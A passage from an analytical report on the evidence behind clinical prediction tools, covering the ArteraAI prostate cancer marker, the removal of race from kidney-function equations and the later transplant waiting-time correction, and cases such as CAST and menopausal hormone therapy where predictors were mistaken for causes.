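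In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (2023), Spratt, Tang and colleagues built the benefit marker in two stages. They first cut digitised biopsy slides from four old randomised trials into more than 2.5 million small squares and trained a neural network to pick out recurring tissue features, without any information about the patients. They then adapted an earlier prognostic model to combine these image features with clinical data. According to Sayyid and Klaassen, the earlier model's clinical inputs were age, tumour stage, the Gleason score (a pathologist's grade) and PSA (a protein measured in the blood). Image features and the Gleason score together account for more than 86% of the new model's output.

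The second stage used 2,024 men from two of the trials. Every man in one trial received hormone therapy and no man in the other did, but the two groups also differed in other aspects of their treatment. The model could have picked up those differences instead of the effect of the drugs. However, the developers tested the marker on a fifth trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy, so a marker that reflected only differences between trials should fail there.

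The model outputs a continuous number, and the developers set the threshold at its 67th percentile. They chose this value because it gave the largest difference in treatment effect between the two groups in their tuning data, and because it produced groups of a practical size. They then locked the model and gave it to two biostatisticians for the final test. The paper calls them independent, but both list Artera as their affiliation.

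### The treatment-interaction test

RTOG 9408 had usable slides for 1,594 men, who were followed for a median of 14.9 years. The hazard ratio in the table is the rate of distant metastasis with hormone therapy divided by the rate without it, so a value below 1 favours the therapy.

| Group | Men | Metastasis at 15 years, radiotherapy alone | Metastasis at 15 years, with hormone therapy | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
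|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.64 (0.45–0.90) |
| Marker-positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) |
| Marker-negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |

Hormone therapy has a clear effect in marker-positive men and no clear effect in marker-negative men. Chance can easily produce such a difference between two parts of a trial, so validating the marker requires a test for interaction, which checks whether the two hazard ratios differ by more than chance would explain.

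A reader can approximate the interaction test from the published figures alone. The natural logarithms of 0.34 and 0.92 are −1.08 and −0.08, a difference of 1.00. The widths of the confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 0.31 and 0.23, which combine to 0.38. Dividing 1.00 by 0.38 gives 2.6. If the marker made no difference, a result at least that large in either direction would occur about 0.9% of the time. This agrees with the interaction p-value of 0.01 in the April 2023 preprint by Spratt and colleagues.

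The p-value of 0.002 on Artera's web page seems to come from a conference abstract, *An AI-derived digital pathology-based biomarker to predict the benefit of androgen deprivation* (Spratt, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which appears to describe an earlier version of the marker. The page combines the abstract's patient numbers and p-value with the hazard ratios from the 2023 paper.

| | 2022 abstract | 2023 paper | Artera's page |
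|---|---|---|---|
| Men tested | 1,719 | 1,594 | 1,719 |
| Marker-positive | 673 | 543 | 673 |
| Marker-negative | 1,046 | 1,051 | 1,046 |
| Hazard ratio, positive | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Hazard ratio, negative | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Interaction p-value | 0.0021 | 0.01 (preprint) | 0.002 |

The correct p-value for the published marker is therefore about 0.01, which is still reasonable evidence of a real difference, though weaker than the company's page suggests. The abstract also shows that the developers tested both versions on RTOG 9408, so the trial was no longer fresh validation data when they locked the second one. The two results therefore don't count as independent confirmations, although there is no sign that the developers tuned the marker to get a better result, since the second result was weaker than the first.

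The evidence that marker-negative men don't benefit from hormone therapy is weaker than the evidence that marker-positive men do. For marker-negative men, the confidence interval for the difference in metastasis at 15 years runs from 2.8 percentage points worse with hormone therapy to 3.7 points better. If the benefit were 3.7 points, treating 27 of these men would prevent one metastasis. Deaths from prostate cancer were also slightly lower with hormone therapy (5.3% against 6.5%), but the difference could be due to chance. Spratt and colleagues found no significant interaction between the marker and treatment for overall survival, which they attribute to 78% of the deaths having other causes.

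### Level IB, category 2A and FDA authorisation

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres, publishes guidelines that doctors and insurers widely follow. In 2023, its prostate cancer guideline listed the ArteraAI test as prognostic only, in category 2B. *ArteraAI Prostate Test included in NCCN guidelines* (Clarke, 2024) reports that in March 2024 the guideline moved the test up to category 2A, with "Level IB" evidence, and also listed it as predictive.

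Level IB comes from a scale that Simon, Paik and Hayes proposed in 2009 for judging markers tested on stored samples. The letter A means a trial designed to test the marker, and B means a study of stored samples from a trial designed for another purpose. The numeral rates the overall strength of the evidence. Type B studies can reach level I only if at least one further study confirms the first, and a single study is level II. Targeted Oncology's *NCCN Recommends First AI Prognostic Tool in Prostate Cancer* (2024) explained the rating with a different scale's definition, randomised trials with narrow confidence intervals.

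Sayyid and Klaassen apply the IB rating to the test's ability to sort men by risk, for which there are data from five trials. The evidence of benefit from short-term hormone therapy comes from RTOG 9408 alone, so on a strict reading of the Simon scale, that evidence is level II.

NCCN's categories reflect both how much the panel agrees and how strong the evidence is. Category 1 means almost unanimous agreement based on high-level evidence. Category 2A means the same agreement based on lower-level evidence, and 2B means weaker agreement based on similar evidence. Clarke's article, which relies on a company press release, mentions the consensus but not the lower-level evidence. In Sayyid and Klaassen's summary of the advice, doctors should recommend hormone therapy to marker-positive men at intermediate risk, while marker-negative men "may consider" radiotherapy alone. This advice fits the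 data fairly well.

As with PREVENT, some of the people who develop the test also help write the guideline. Daniel Spratt, first author of the 2023 paper, is also first author of *NCCN Guidelines® Insights* (Spratt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the prostate panel's recent discussions. That article doesn't show that he took part in the 2024 decision to list the test.

In July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised ArteraAI Prostate only to estimate a man's ten-year risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. The authorisation does not cover choosing hormone therapy. The authorised software also uses images alone, while the test in the NCCN guideline uses clinical data as well. Artera sells that test through its own laboratory and states on its web page that the FDA has not cleared or approved it.

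The FDA's evidence came from 886 patients at three US sites. Ten-year metastasis risk was 28.1% in the high-risk category and 3.3% in the low-risk category, against 8.1% overall. According to the FDA's summary, African American men in the low-risk category had a risk of 9.0%, higher than the overall risk. This estimate is very imprecise because the study included only 72 African American men, but doctors still have reason to be careful about reassuring African American men who get a low-risk result.

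The order created a new class of device and set conditions that later products of the same kind must meet. Validation data must be independent of the development data, so a recommendation of the 2012 report is now a legal requirement for these products. The order does not require companies to publish their data or code. Artera may add new slide scanners under a plan approved in advance, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a breast cancer product from Artera under the same class.

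### Are archived trials enough?

Archived trials have two advantages for testing a marker like this. Random assignment still protects the comparison, even though the marker didn't exist when the men enrolled, because the software reads slides from before treatment. Archived trials also already have long follow-up. A new trial starting now wouldn't have 15-year outcomes until about 2041, and by then both the software and the treatments would probably be out of date.

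The main objection is that nobody has shown that assigning treatment by the score leads to good outcomes. Jason Efstathiou, a radiation oncologist at Harvard, told a 2026 conference that such after-the-fact analyses only generate hypotheses until someone tests them prospectively, according to UroToday's *APCCC 2026* (2026). The review *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* adds that archived samples may not reflect how ordinary laboratories prepare and scan tissue. Men also now receive higher radiation doses than most men in the old trials did, which may reduce the benefit of hormone therapy.

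Newer studies fill only part of the gap:

- Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker*, tested a related marker for long-term hormone therapy in high-risk men, again on an archived trial. It is a different model for a different decision.
- Klaassen (2026) reports that Artera's prognostic score did better than standard criteria in CHHiP, a British radiotherapy trial. This supports the risk estimates but does not test the benefit marker.
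- Two randomised trials, GUIDANCE and PREDICT-RT, are adjusting treatment according to a score, but the score is Decipher, a rival test that measures 22 genes.

ASTuTE, an Australian study, tracks how doctors and patients use the ArteraAI result. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its first 200 men. Before the test, 74 of them planned to have hormone therapy, and 52 dropped the plan afterwards. Only 3 of the other 126 men switched to having it. The study has no control group and has not yet reported cancer outcomes. Artera is a research partner, and two of its employees are co-authors.

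Only 15% of the men in ASTuTE were marker-positive, compared with 34% in RTOG 9408. Differences in the patients, slides or scanners could explain the gap, and it means the company's claim that about a third of men benefit may not apply in current practice.

Doctors and patients also relied on the prognostic score more than on the benefit marker. Of 13 marker-positive men with a low risk of metastasis, 12 decided against the drugs. This is sensible, because even a hazard ratio of 0.34 would lower a ten-year risk of 2.6%, the median among the higher-risk men in the study, by only about 1.7 percentage points. For the same reason, errors in the benefit marker do less harm to low-risk men than to men whose risk is 10% or higher.

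The archived evidence justifies offering the test and telling a marker-negative man that he can reasonably skip hormone therapy, but not a binding rule, such as an insurer refusing to pay for it for such men, because the data can't rule out a benefit that many men would want.

### Qualifying a biomarker for drug trials

The FDA has a separate procedure, called qualification, for markers that companies want to use when they test new drugs. A developer submits a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering evidence, then the full evidence, and the FDA can stop the process at any stage. The FDA qualifies a marker only for a stated "context of use". Any drug developer can then use the marker for that purpose without justifying it again.

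The first AI tool to complete this process was AIM-NASH, which the FDA (2025) qualified on December 8, 2025. It analyses images of liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease, and scores fat, inflammation and scarring on an existing scale. A pathologist reviews the slide and accepts or rejects each score. Reuters reports that any drug development programme can use the tool for its qualified purpose. HLTH's *PathAI Secures FDA Qualification for AIM-MASH* (2025) reports that the European Medicines Agency had qualified it earlier.

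AIM-NASH had an easier test to pass than ArteraAI's benefit marker. It measures features that pathologists already score, so the FDA could compare its results with an expert consensus. Pathologists using the tool agreed with that consensus about as well as individual pathologists without it. No expert can tell from a prostate biopsy whether hormone therapy will help, so the only way to check the ArteraAI marker is to compare treated and untreated men over many years.

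## Removing a factor from a binding rule: race in kidney-function equations

For about two decades, US laboratories routinely raised estimates of kidney function by 16% or 21% if the patient was Black, which could delay the start of a transplant candidate's waiting time by years. This happened even though doctors can check the estimate against a direct measurement, which should make errors much easier to catch than errors in a prostate cancer marker.

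The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it is slow and costly because hospital staff must infuse a tracer and track how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories therefore usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. They report the estimate, called eGFR, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Muscle mass, diet and some drugs also affect creatinine, so the equations include age and sex as rough adjustments.

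### Where the race term came from

*A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999) introduced the race term. The study used direct GFR measurements from 1,628 patients with kidney disease in a trial of low-protein diets and blood pressure control. The researchers fitted an equation to 1,070 of these patients by stepwise regression and tested it on the other 558. At the same creatinine level, Black patients had a higher measured GFR, so the regression kept race as a factor. In the simplified version that laboratories adopted, the term raises a Black patient's eGFR by 21%.

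The developers supported the term by citing earlier studies in which Black people had more muscle on average than White people. In *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) object that those studies used convenience samples and lacked validated ways to measure muscle. They add that the trial's staff assigned race by skin colour, and that the analysis counted 127 Hispanic, Asian and other participants as White.

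In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration published a more accurate equation, based on data from 8,254 people in ten studies. Almost a third of these people were Black, and the race term shrank to 16%. Mohottige and colleagues question how representative the Black participants were, because many came from one study of people with high blood pressure that included no one with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease.

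The racial difference in creatinine is real, but muscle explains little of it. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, studied 1,248 Americans with kidney disease whose GFR they had measured directly. Black participants had 10.7% more creatinine than others of the same age, sex and measured GFR. The race term in their equation was 12.8% without adjustment for body composition, and adding height, lean mass, urinary creatinine and other variables reduced it only to 8.7%. Black participants also reported eating less protein, so diet doesn't explain the difference either.

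The cause may be partly genetic. In *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* (2025), Sharma, Astore and colleagues studied 18,979 Americans of mixed African and European ancestry without diagnosed kidney disease. They found variants near a gene that helps the body make creatine, which breaks down into creatinine. The leading variant has a frequency of 41% in people of African ancestry and 0.1% in people of European ancestry. A score based on ten variants accounted for the whole association between ancestry and creatinine. However, the researchers chose variants that were more common in people of African ancestry and tested the score on the same participants, which weakens that result. The gene's function still makes the explanation plausible. At a frequency of 41%, about a third of people of African ancestry would carry no copy of the variant, so a multiplier for every Black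 patient would overcorrect for many of them.

### How the term became binding

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the US transplant waiting list. An adult's waiting time for a kidney starts on the earliest of three dates, as Howell (2023) sets out in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*:

- the date of registration, if the patient's GFR is already 20 or less
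- the date after registration when it falls to 20 or less
- the date when the patient starts regular dialysis.

This rule didn't mention race, but some of the equations that laboratories used included it. Until July 2022, OPTN let hospitals choose equations with or without a race term, so two Black patients with identical blood tests could have a different status at different hospitals. OPTN also used eGFR thresholds in other rules, including the one for combined liver and kidney transplants.

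For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the 2009 equation and its 2021 replacement are:

2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 55-year-old Black man with creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 21.5 (141 × 0.1936 × 0.6795 × 1.159), so he can't start earning waiting time unless he is on dialysis. The 2021 equation gives 19.8 (142 × 0.1960 × 0.7103), so he can start earning it without being on dialysis.

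| Man aged 55 | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR at creatinine of 3.5, Black | 21.5 | 19.8 |
| eGFR at creatinine of 3.5, not Black | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20, Black | 3.72 | 3.47 |
| Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20, not Black | 3.29 | 3.47 |

Under the new equation, Black patients qualify earlier and everyone else qualifies slightly later. The more slowly a Black patient's kidneys were failing, the longer the old equation delayed him. If his eGFR fell by 1 a year, he would have reached the threshold roughly 20 months later than under the new equation, and if it fell by 3 a year, six or seven months later. Either delay matters because the average wait for a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, is three to five years.

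### The decision to remove it

Critics argued that race is a social category that countries define differently, and can't stand in for a biological trait. Their best empirical evidence came from abroad. If the multiplier captured something Black people share, it should work in Africa, but Mohottige and colleagues cite studies in which the equations performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana. Equations with the race term also substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry in Europe.

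The critics also objected that the race term made kidney disease look milder in Black Americans, who develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of White Americans. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that their eGFR fell below 20 sooner when calculated without the race term.

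The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force in July 2020. Over ten months, it judged the options on six criteria, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. Agreement with measured GFR was one of them, and others included the availability of tests, the consequences for care and the diversity of the data. In 2021 the task force recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new creatinine equation without race. Four of the equation's developers sat on the task force, and there were similar overlaps for PREVENT and the prostate cancer guideline.

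OPTN's board banned race-inclusive calculations in June 2022, and the ban took effect on July 27. The network did not require a particular equation, so hospitals can adopt better ones as they appear.

### Is the new equation more accurate?

The task force could have kept the 2009 equation and deleted the race term, as some hospitals had already done. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that this would have classified about 981,000 more Black adults as having kidney disease. The developers of the 2021 equation instead refitted the model to the same data without race, which also changed the other weights. They then tested several equations on 4,050 people from other studies, 579 of them Black.

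| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR (Black, others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1%, 89.5% |
| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4%, 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2%, 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5%, 90.8% |

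OPTN expected the change to make estimates more accurate for Black candidates. These results don't support that expectation for the creatinine-only equation. Its median error is about as large as before for Black participants, but in the opposite direction, and larger for everyone else. When the developers accounted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the old equation's error in Black participants disappeared. Hsu and colleagues also found that leaving race out made estimates worse. In their data, the share of Black participants whose estimate was within 10% of measured GFR fell from 42% to 31%.

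Refitting also can't close the gap between the groups' median errors, which is 7.6 whether the race term is deleted or the whole equation is refitted. When the developers changed the proportion of Black participants in the data, both errors moved up or down together and the gap stayed the same. Any equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex has to split the error between the groups somehow, and in this one the split depends on the proportion of participants who happened to be Black, 31.5%.

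This evidence does not establish which equation is better for transplant candidates. The test contains almost no evidence about accuracy near the threshold of 20, because the 579 Black participants had an average measured GFR of 84, close to normal, and only 14 of them were below 30. Errors for individual patients are also much larger than the race term's effect. Even an estimate within 30% of a true GFR of 20 could be from 14 to 26. But individual errors go in both directions, while the race term shifted every Black patient's estimate in the same direction.

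Some critics of the change worry more about people who aren't Black. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, says the new equation would remove the diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million of them. The equation's developers projected about 3 million. Most of those affected have moderately reduced function and are a long way from needing a transplant, but some could miss treatment that would slow the disease.

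Drug dosing is a more serious objection. Doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when eGFR is low, so an underestimate can deprive a Black patient of a useful drug, and an overestimate can expose someone else to an unsafe dose. A study of 9,522 Black adults, summarised in the NHS's *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function*, found that removing the race adjustment could move 29.1% of those with kidney disease to a more severe stage. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* adds that the studies behind the equations typically left out cancer patients, who often take drugs that need careful dosing.

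Supporters of the change reply that most errors remain within the 30% margin that doctors usually accept. They also argue that recognising kidney disease earlier is valuable in a group with high rates of kidney failure. This second point is a good argument for referring patients to a specialist or a transplant centre sooner, but it doesn't apply to drug doses.

Much of the dispute would disappear if laboratories measured cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter. Hsu and colleagues found practically no difference in cystatin C between Black and other participants with the same measured GFR, age and sex. A cystatin C equation without race was about as accurate for Black participants as a creatinine equation with race. In the developers' test, the equation that combined creatinine and cystatin C was the most accurate overall. However, *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations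 to predict adverse outcome* describes the cystatin C test as relatively expensive and not widely available. Hsu's team expected the price to fall if more laboratories used the test, according to Kaiser Permanente (2021).

Europe's federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*. The man in the example would therefore have an eGFR of 18.5 in Europe and 19.8 in the United States. The federation also recommends wider use of cystatin C.

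### Giving back the waiting time

The July 2022 ban applied to new registrations and did not restore the waiting time Black patients had already lost. In December 2022 OPTN's board approved a correction, which took effect on January 5, 2023. The original proposal, OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, only encouraged hospitals to take part, but the final policy required it. Every kidney programme had a year to notify its candidates, search for old test results, submit corrections for everyone eligible and confirm to OPTN that it had finished.

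Medicine rarely corrects past decisions retroactively, although criminal law does something similar when it reduces sentences already imposed. It was feasible here because staff could recalculate an old eGFR from a stored creatinine result, and because the harm was lost waiting time, which the network could credit to patients.

The credit was more generous than a simple recalculation would have been. Ordinarily, a candidate whose GFR falls to 20 before registration earns waiting time only from the date of registration. Jazmin Evans registered in 2019, but her credit ran from a blood test in 2015. The correction treats patients as if they would have registered as soon as they qualified. Some would have registered later, but nobody can tell which ones, and the old estimates may have delayed their referral.

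Howell reports that the network completed 6,103 corrections in the first six months. The median credit was 1.7 years, a quarter of candidates gained more than 2.8 years, and the largest credit was 16.4 years. By July 5, 2023, 491 people with corrected waiting times had received a kidney from a deceased donor. Only 12 of 232 programmes had confirmed by that date, six months before the deadline, that they had finished.

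A later study by Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction. The share varied between centres, according to *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026). Schold suggests that some centres may have been better at finding old results, and that patients with better access to care had more results to find.

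Missing records were a major problem at one centre, described in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. It identified 274 Black patients as eligible:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received a correction | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

The patients without records probably include people who saw a doctor only when their kidneys had almost failed. A correction that depends on old blood tests does not help them, even if they waited as long as anyone else.

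### Effect on transplants

The ban alone had little visible effect in its first year. Howell found that the share of Black recipients who had a transplant before needing dialysis rose from 11.7% to 13.9%. Deaths among Black candidates on the waiting list also fell, but so did deaths in every other group.

The correction had a clearer effect. In a March 2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black. They used an interrupted time series, which tests whether a rate jumps or its trend changes when a policy begins. By June 2025 the corrections totaled 51,061 years of waiting time, according to HealthDay (2026).

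| | Black candidates | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Change when the policy began, transplants per 1,000 listings | +5.3 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Trend afterwards, per month | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Nobody assigned the policy at random, so something else in early 2023 could have contributed to the jump. But it would have had to affect Black candidates and hardly anyone else, so the correction is the most likely cause.

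Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive, in *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, that the gains had levelled off because the policy was a one-time correction for a historical wrong. That plausibly explains why there was no further rise, but not the decline, which was equally fast among other candidates and so probably has a cause that affects everyone. At 0.10 a month, the decline would take more than four years to cancel out the initial jump.

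The study found no significant change in the transplant rate for non-Black candidates. If every extra kidney transplanted into a Black candidate would otherwise have gone to a non-Black candidate, that rate should have dropped by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. A growing supply may have helped, since Howell counted 26,835 kidney transplants in the year after the ban, up from 24,435 the year before.

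The study covers only people who reached the waiting list. Black patients whose doctors never referred them because of an inflated eGFR had no waiting time to correct.

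## When a predictor is treated as a cause

Creatinine helps doctors estimate kidney function, but they don't treat kidney disease by lowering it. A patient who changed his diet might lower his blood creatinine without improving his kidneys. Elsewhere in medicine, doctors have acted on the predictor itself. They gave heart patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, and they gave healthy women hormones to prevent heart disease, until randomised trials found that the treatments did harm.

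A factor can predict an outcome reliably and still mislead anyone who acts on it. One reason is confounding, where something else affects both the factor and the outcome. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so cleaning the fingers doesn't lower the risk. Another reason is selection, where the way people enter a data set distorts the association. A study of people who have already taken a drug for years leaves out anyone the drug killed in the first month. Past treatment can also mislead, because if doctors already give extra care to people with some factor, the data show those people's risk with that care.

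Replication in similar data doesn't solve any of these problems. If the same kinds of people take a drug everywhere, a new cohort will show the same misleading association, and a larger one will only narrow the confidence interval around it.

### Extra heartbeats and the CAST trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for death that doctors often treated with drugs. Abnormal rhythms of this kind predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped. According to Wiki Journal Club, earlier trials had been too small to settle whether suppressing the beats would save lives. It was reasonable to think it would, because an extra beat might set off a fatal rhythm.

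In June 1987, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients at 27 centres who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The trial's design favoured the drugs. Before randomising anyone, the investigators gave patients the drugs openly and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

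In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or one extra death for every 21 patients treated (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). The risk of death from an abnormal rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9), according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. The third drug, moricizine, continued until August 1991, when excess deaths ended that part of the trial too.

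CAST leaves open whether extra beats cause deaths. They may only be a sign of a damaged heart, or they may cause some deaths while the drugs caused more in another way. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the excess deaths to the drugs' effect on hearts with scar tissue and a poor blood supply. A doctor can decide whether to prescribe encainide without knowing which explanation is right. But even good evidence that extra beats cause deaths would not have justified these drugs, because a treatment can change a risk factor and also have other effects.

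Guideline writers later applied the result to drugs and patients that CAST had not tested. They advised against propafenone, a related drug, and against the whole drug class in people with other heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle. Both reviews of flecainide criticise this advice for lack of data. Some caution was reasonable after two similar drugs had more than doubled the death rate, but the wider advice was an extrapolation, like the belief that CAST had overturned.

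### Hormone therapy after menopause

In the 1990s more than one in four US women took oestrogen, alone or with a progestin (a synthetic form of the hormone progesterone), according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). They took it partly for symptoms such as hot flushes and partly because doctors assumed it prevented heart disease and dementia.

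The evidence on heart disease looked strong. The meta-analysis *Estrogen replacement therapy and coronary heart disease* (1991) included 16 studies that followed women over time, and in 15 of them hormone users had less heart disease. Across all types of study, the pooled relative risk was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.61), a 44% lower risk among users. Oestrogen also lowers LDL cholesterol and raises HDL cholesterol, which provided a plausible mechanism. The analysis concluded that confounding was unlikely to explain the result.

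Confounding could have produced exactly that number, however. Suppose that hormones do nothing to the heart, that 2% of health-conscious women and 6% of other women have a heart attack during a study, and that health-conscious women are more likely to take hormones:

| | 1,000 users | 1,000 non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Health-conscious women | 800 | 250 |
| Their heart attacks (2%) | 16 | 5 |
| Other women | 200 | 750 |
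| Their heart attacks (6%) | 12 | 45 |
| All heart attacks | 28 | 50 |

Dividing 28 by 50 gives a relative risk of 0.56, even though the treatment has no effect. The imbalance in this example is large, and researchers can adjust for habits they have measured. But several smaller differences in diet, exercise, income and medical care could together distort the result about as much.

In December 1992 the American College of Physicians published a guideline on preventive hormone therapy. Its analysts put pooled relative risks into a life table to calculate how long-term treatment would change a 50-year-old woman's life expectancy, which makes sense only if the associations are causal. The guideline didn't instruct women to take hormones, and its background paper described the gaps in the evidence. In *Guidelines For Postmenopausal Preventive Hormone Therapy*, Moy and Realini warned that all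 of the estimates came from observational studies, that hormone users might simply lead healthier lives, and that no meta-analysis could correct for this. They still suggested that there could be reasons to give hormones to women who had had a heart attack or a stroke.

HERS, a randomised trial, then tested combined hormones in women with heart disease and found no overall benefit. Grodstein, Manson and Stampfer report in *Postmenopausal Hormone Use and Secondary Prevention of Coronary Events* that women on hormones had more repeat events in the first year and fewer in the final years. If hormones do cause early heart attacks, selection may have made the cohort results look too favourable, because a study that enrols women already taking hormones misses many of those harmed soon after they started.

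The Women's Health Initiative tested whether hormone therapy could prevent disease in more than 26,000 women aged 50 to 79. One trial tested oestrogen plus progestin, and the other tested oestrogen alone. The investigators stopped the combined-hormone trial in 2002, after an average of five years, because of an increased risk of breast cancer. They stopped the oestrogen-only trial in 2004, after about seven years, because oestrogen raised the risk of stroke and did not appear to prevent coronary disease.

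The US Preventive Services Task Force concluded that the harms of combined hormone therapy probably exceeded its preventive benefits for most women. Its *Postmenopausal Hormone Replacement Therapy for the Primary Prevention of Chronic Conditions* lists coronary heart disease, which hormones were supposed to prevent, among the harms, with "fair to good" evidence.

### The second revision

The Task Force had evaluated hormones for prevention, not as a treatment for symptoms. But prescriptions fell steeply among women of all ages, including younger women with symptoms. From 2003 the FDA added safety warnings to the labels of menopausal oestrogen products, eventually including a boxed warning, its most serious kind. Even vaginal products that act locally carried the warnings.

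The women in the trials were 63 years old on average, while the average age at menopause in the United States is 51, a mismatch the FDA (2025) acknowledged when it announced label changes. The FDA cited a survey in which about 34% of women aged 45 to 65 had moderate to severe hot flushes or night sweats. That share of the 41 million US women of about that age would be roughly 14 million, but only about 2 million received a prescription for whole-body hormone therapy in 2020.

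In November 2025 the FDA asked manufacturers to change the labels as follows:

- Cardiovascular disease and breast cancer leave the boxed warning but remain elsewhere on the labels of whole-body products.
- The warning about dementia disappears from the label altogether.
- The boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining stays on whole-body products that contain only oestrogen.
- Labels of whole-body products advise considering treatment for moderate to severe hot flushes in women who are under 60 or within ten years of menopause.

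The FDA approved the first six new labels in February 2026 and three more in October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

The case for treating symptoms with hormones is strong. In ABC News' *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (2026), Stephanie Faubion, medical director of The Menopause Society, calls it undisputed that hormones are the most effective therapy for hot flushes. A woman of 51 who takes hormones for hot flushes can notice the benefit, and her risks may be lower than those found in women of 63.

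The case for prevention is weaker. In February 2026 the FDA said that randomised studies show fewer deaths and fractures among women who start hormone therapy within ten years of menopause. Officials had earlier suggested that starting early may also reduce heart disease and Alzheimer's disease. But none of the studies cited for removing the warnings was a large placebo-controlled trial, according to Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy*. The suggestion about heart disease repeats the 1991 claim but limits it to younger women.

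Hormones could still protect some women against heart disease. The cohorts and the trials may have disagreed because of confounding, or because many women in the cohorts started hormones near menopause and most women in the trials started years later. The 1991 analysis contained a hint of the second explanation. When researchers reanalysed the one study that had found more heart disease among users, younger women seemed to benefit and older women seemed to be harmed, though neither result was statistically significant. The Women's Health Initiative's separate results for younger women still compare randomly assigned groups. But as with the ArteraAI marker, the evidence should include a test for interaction, here a test of whether the effect differs by age. That test has little power because heart attacks are rare among women in their fifties.

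The FDA convened an informal expert panel and invited public comment but didn't hold a formal advisory committee meeting. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, warned that broad label changes could make potential harms less visible, and that women with a history of hormone-sensitive cancer need clear information about risk.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a US research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains why the project still decided against using them on patients.

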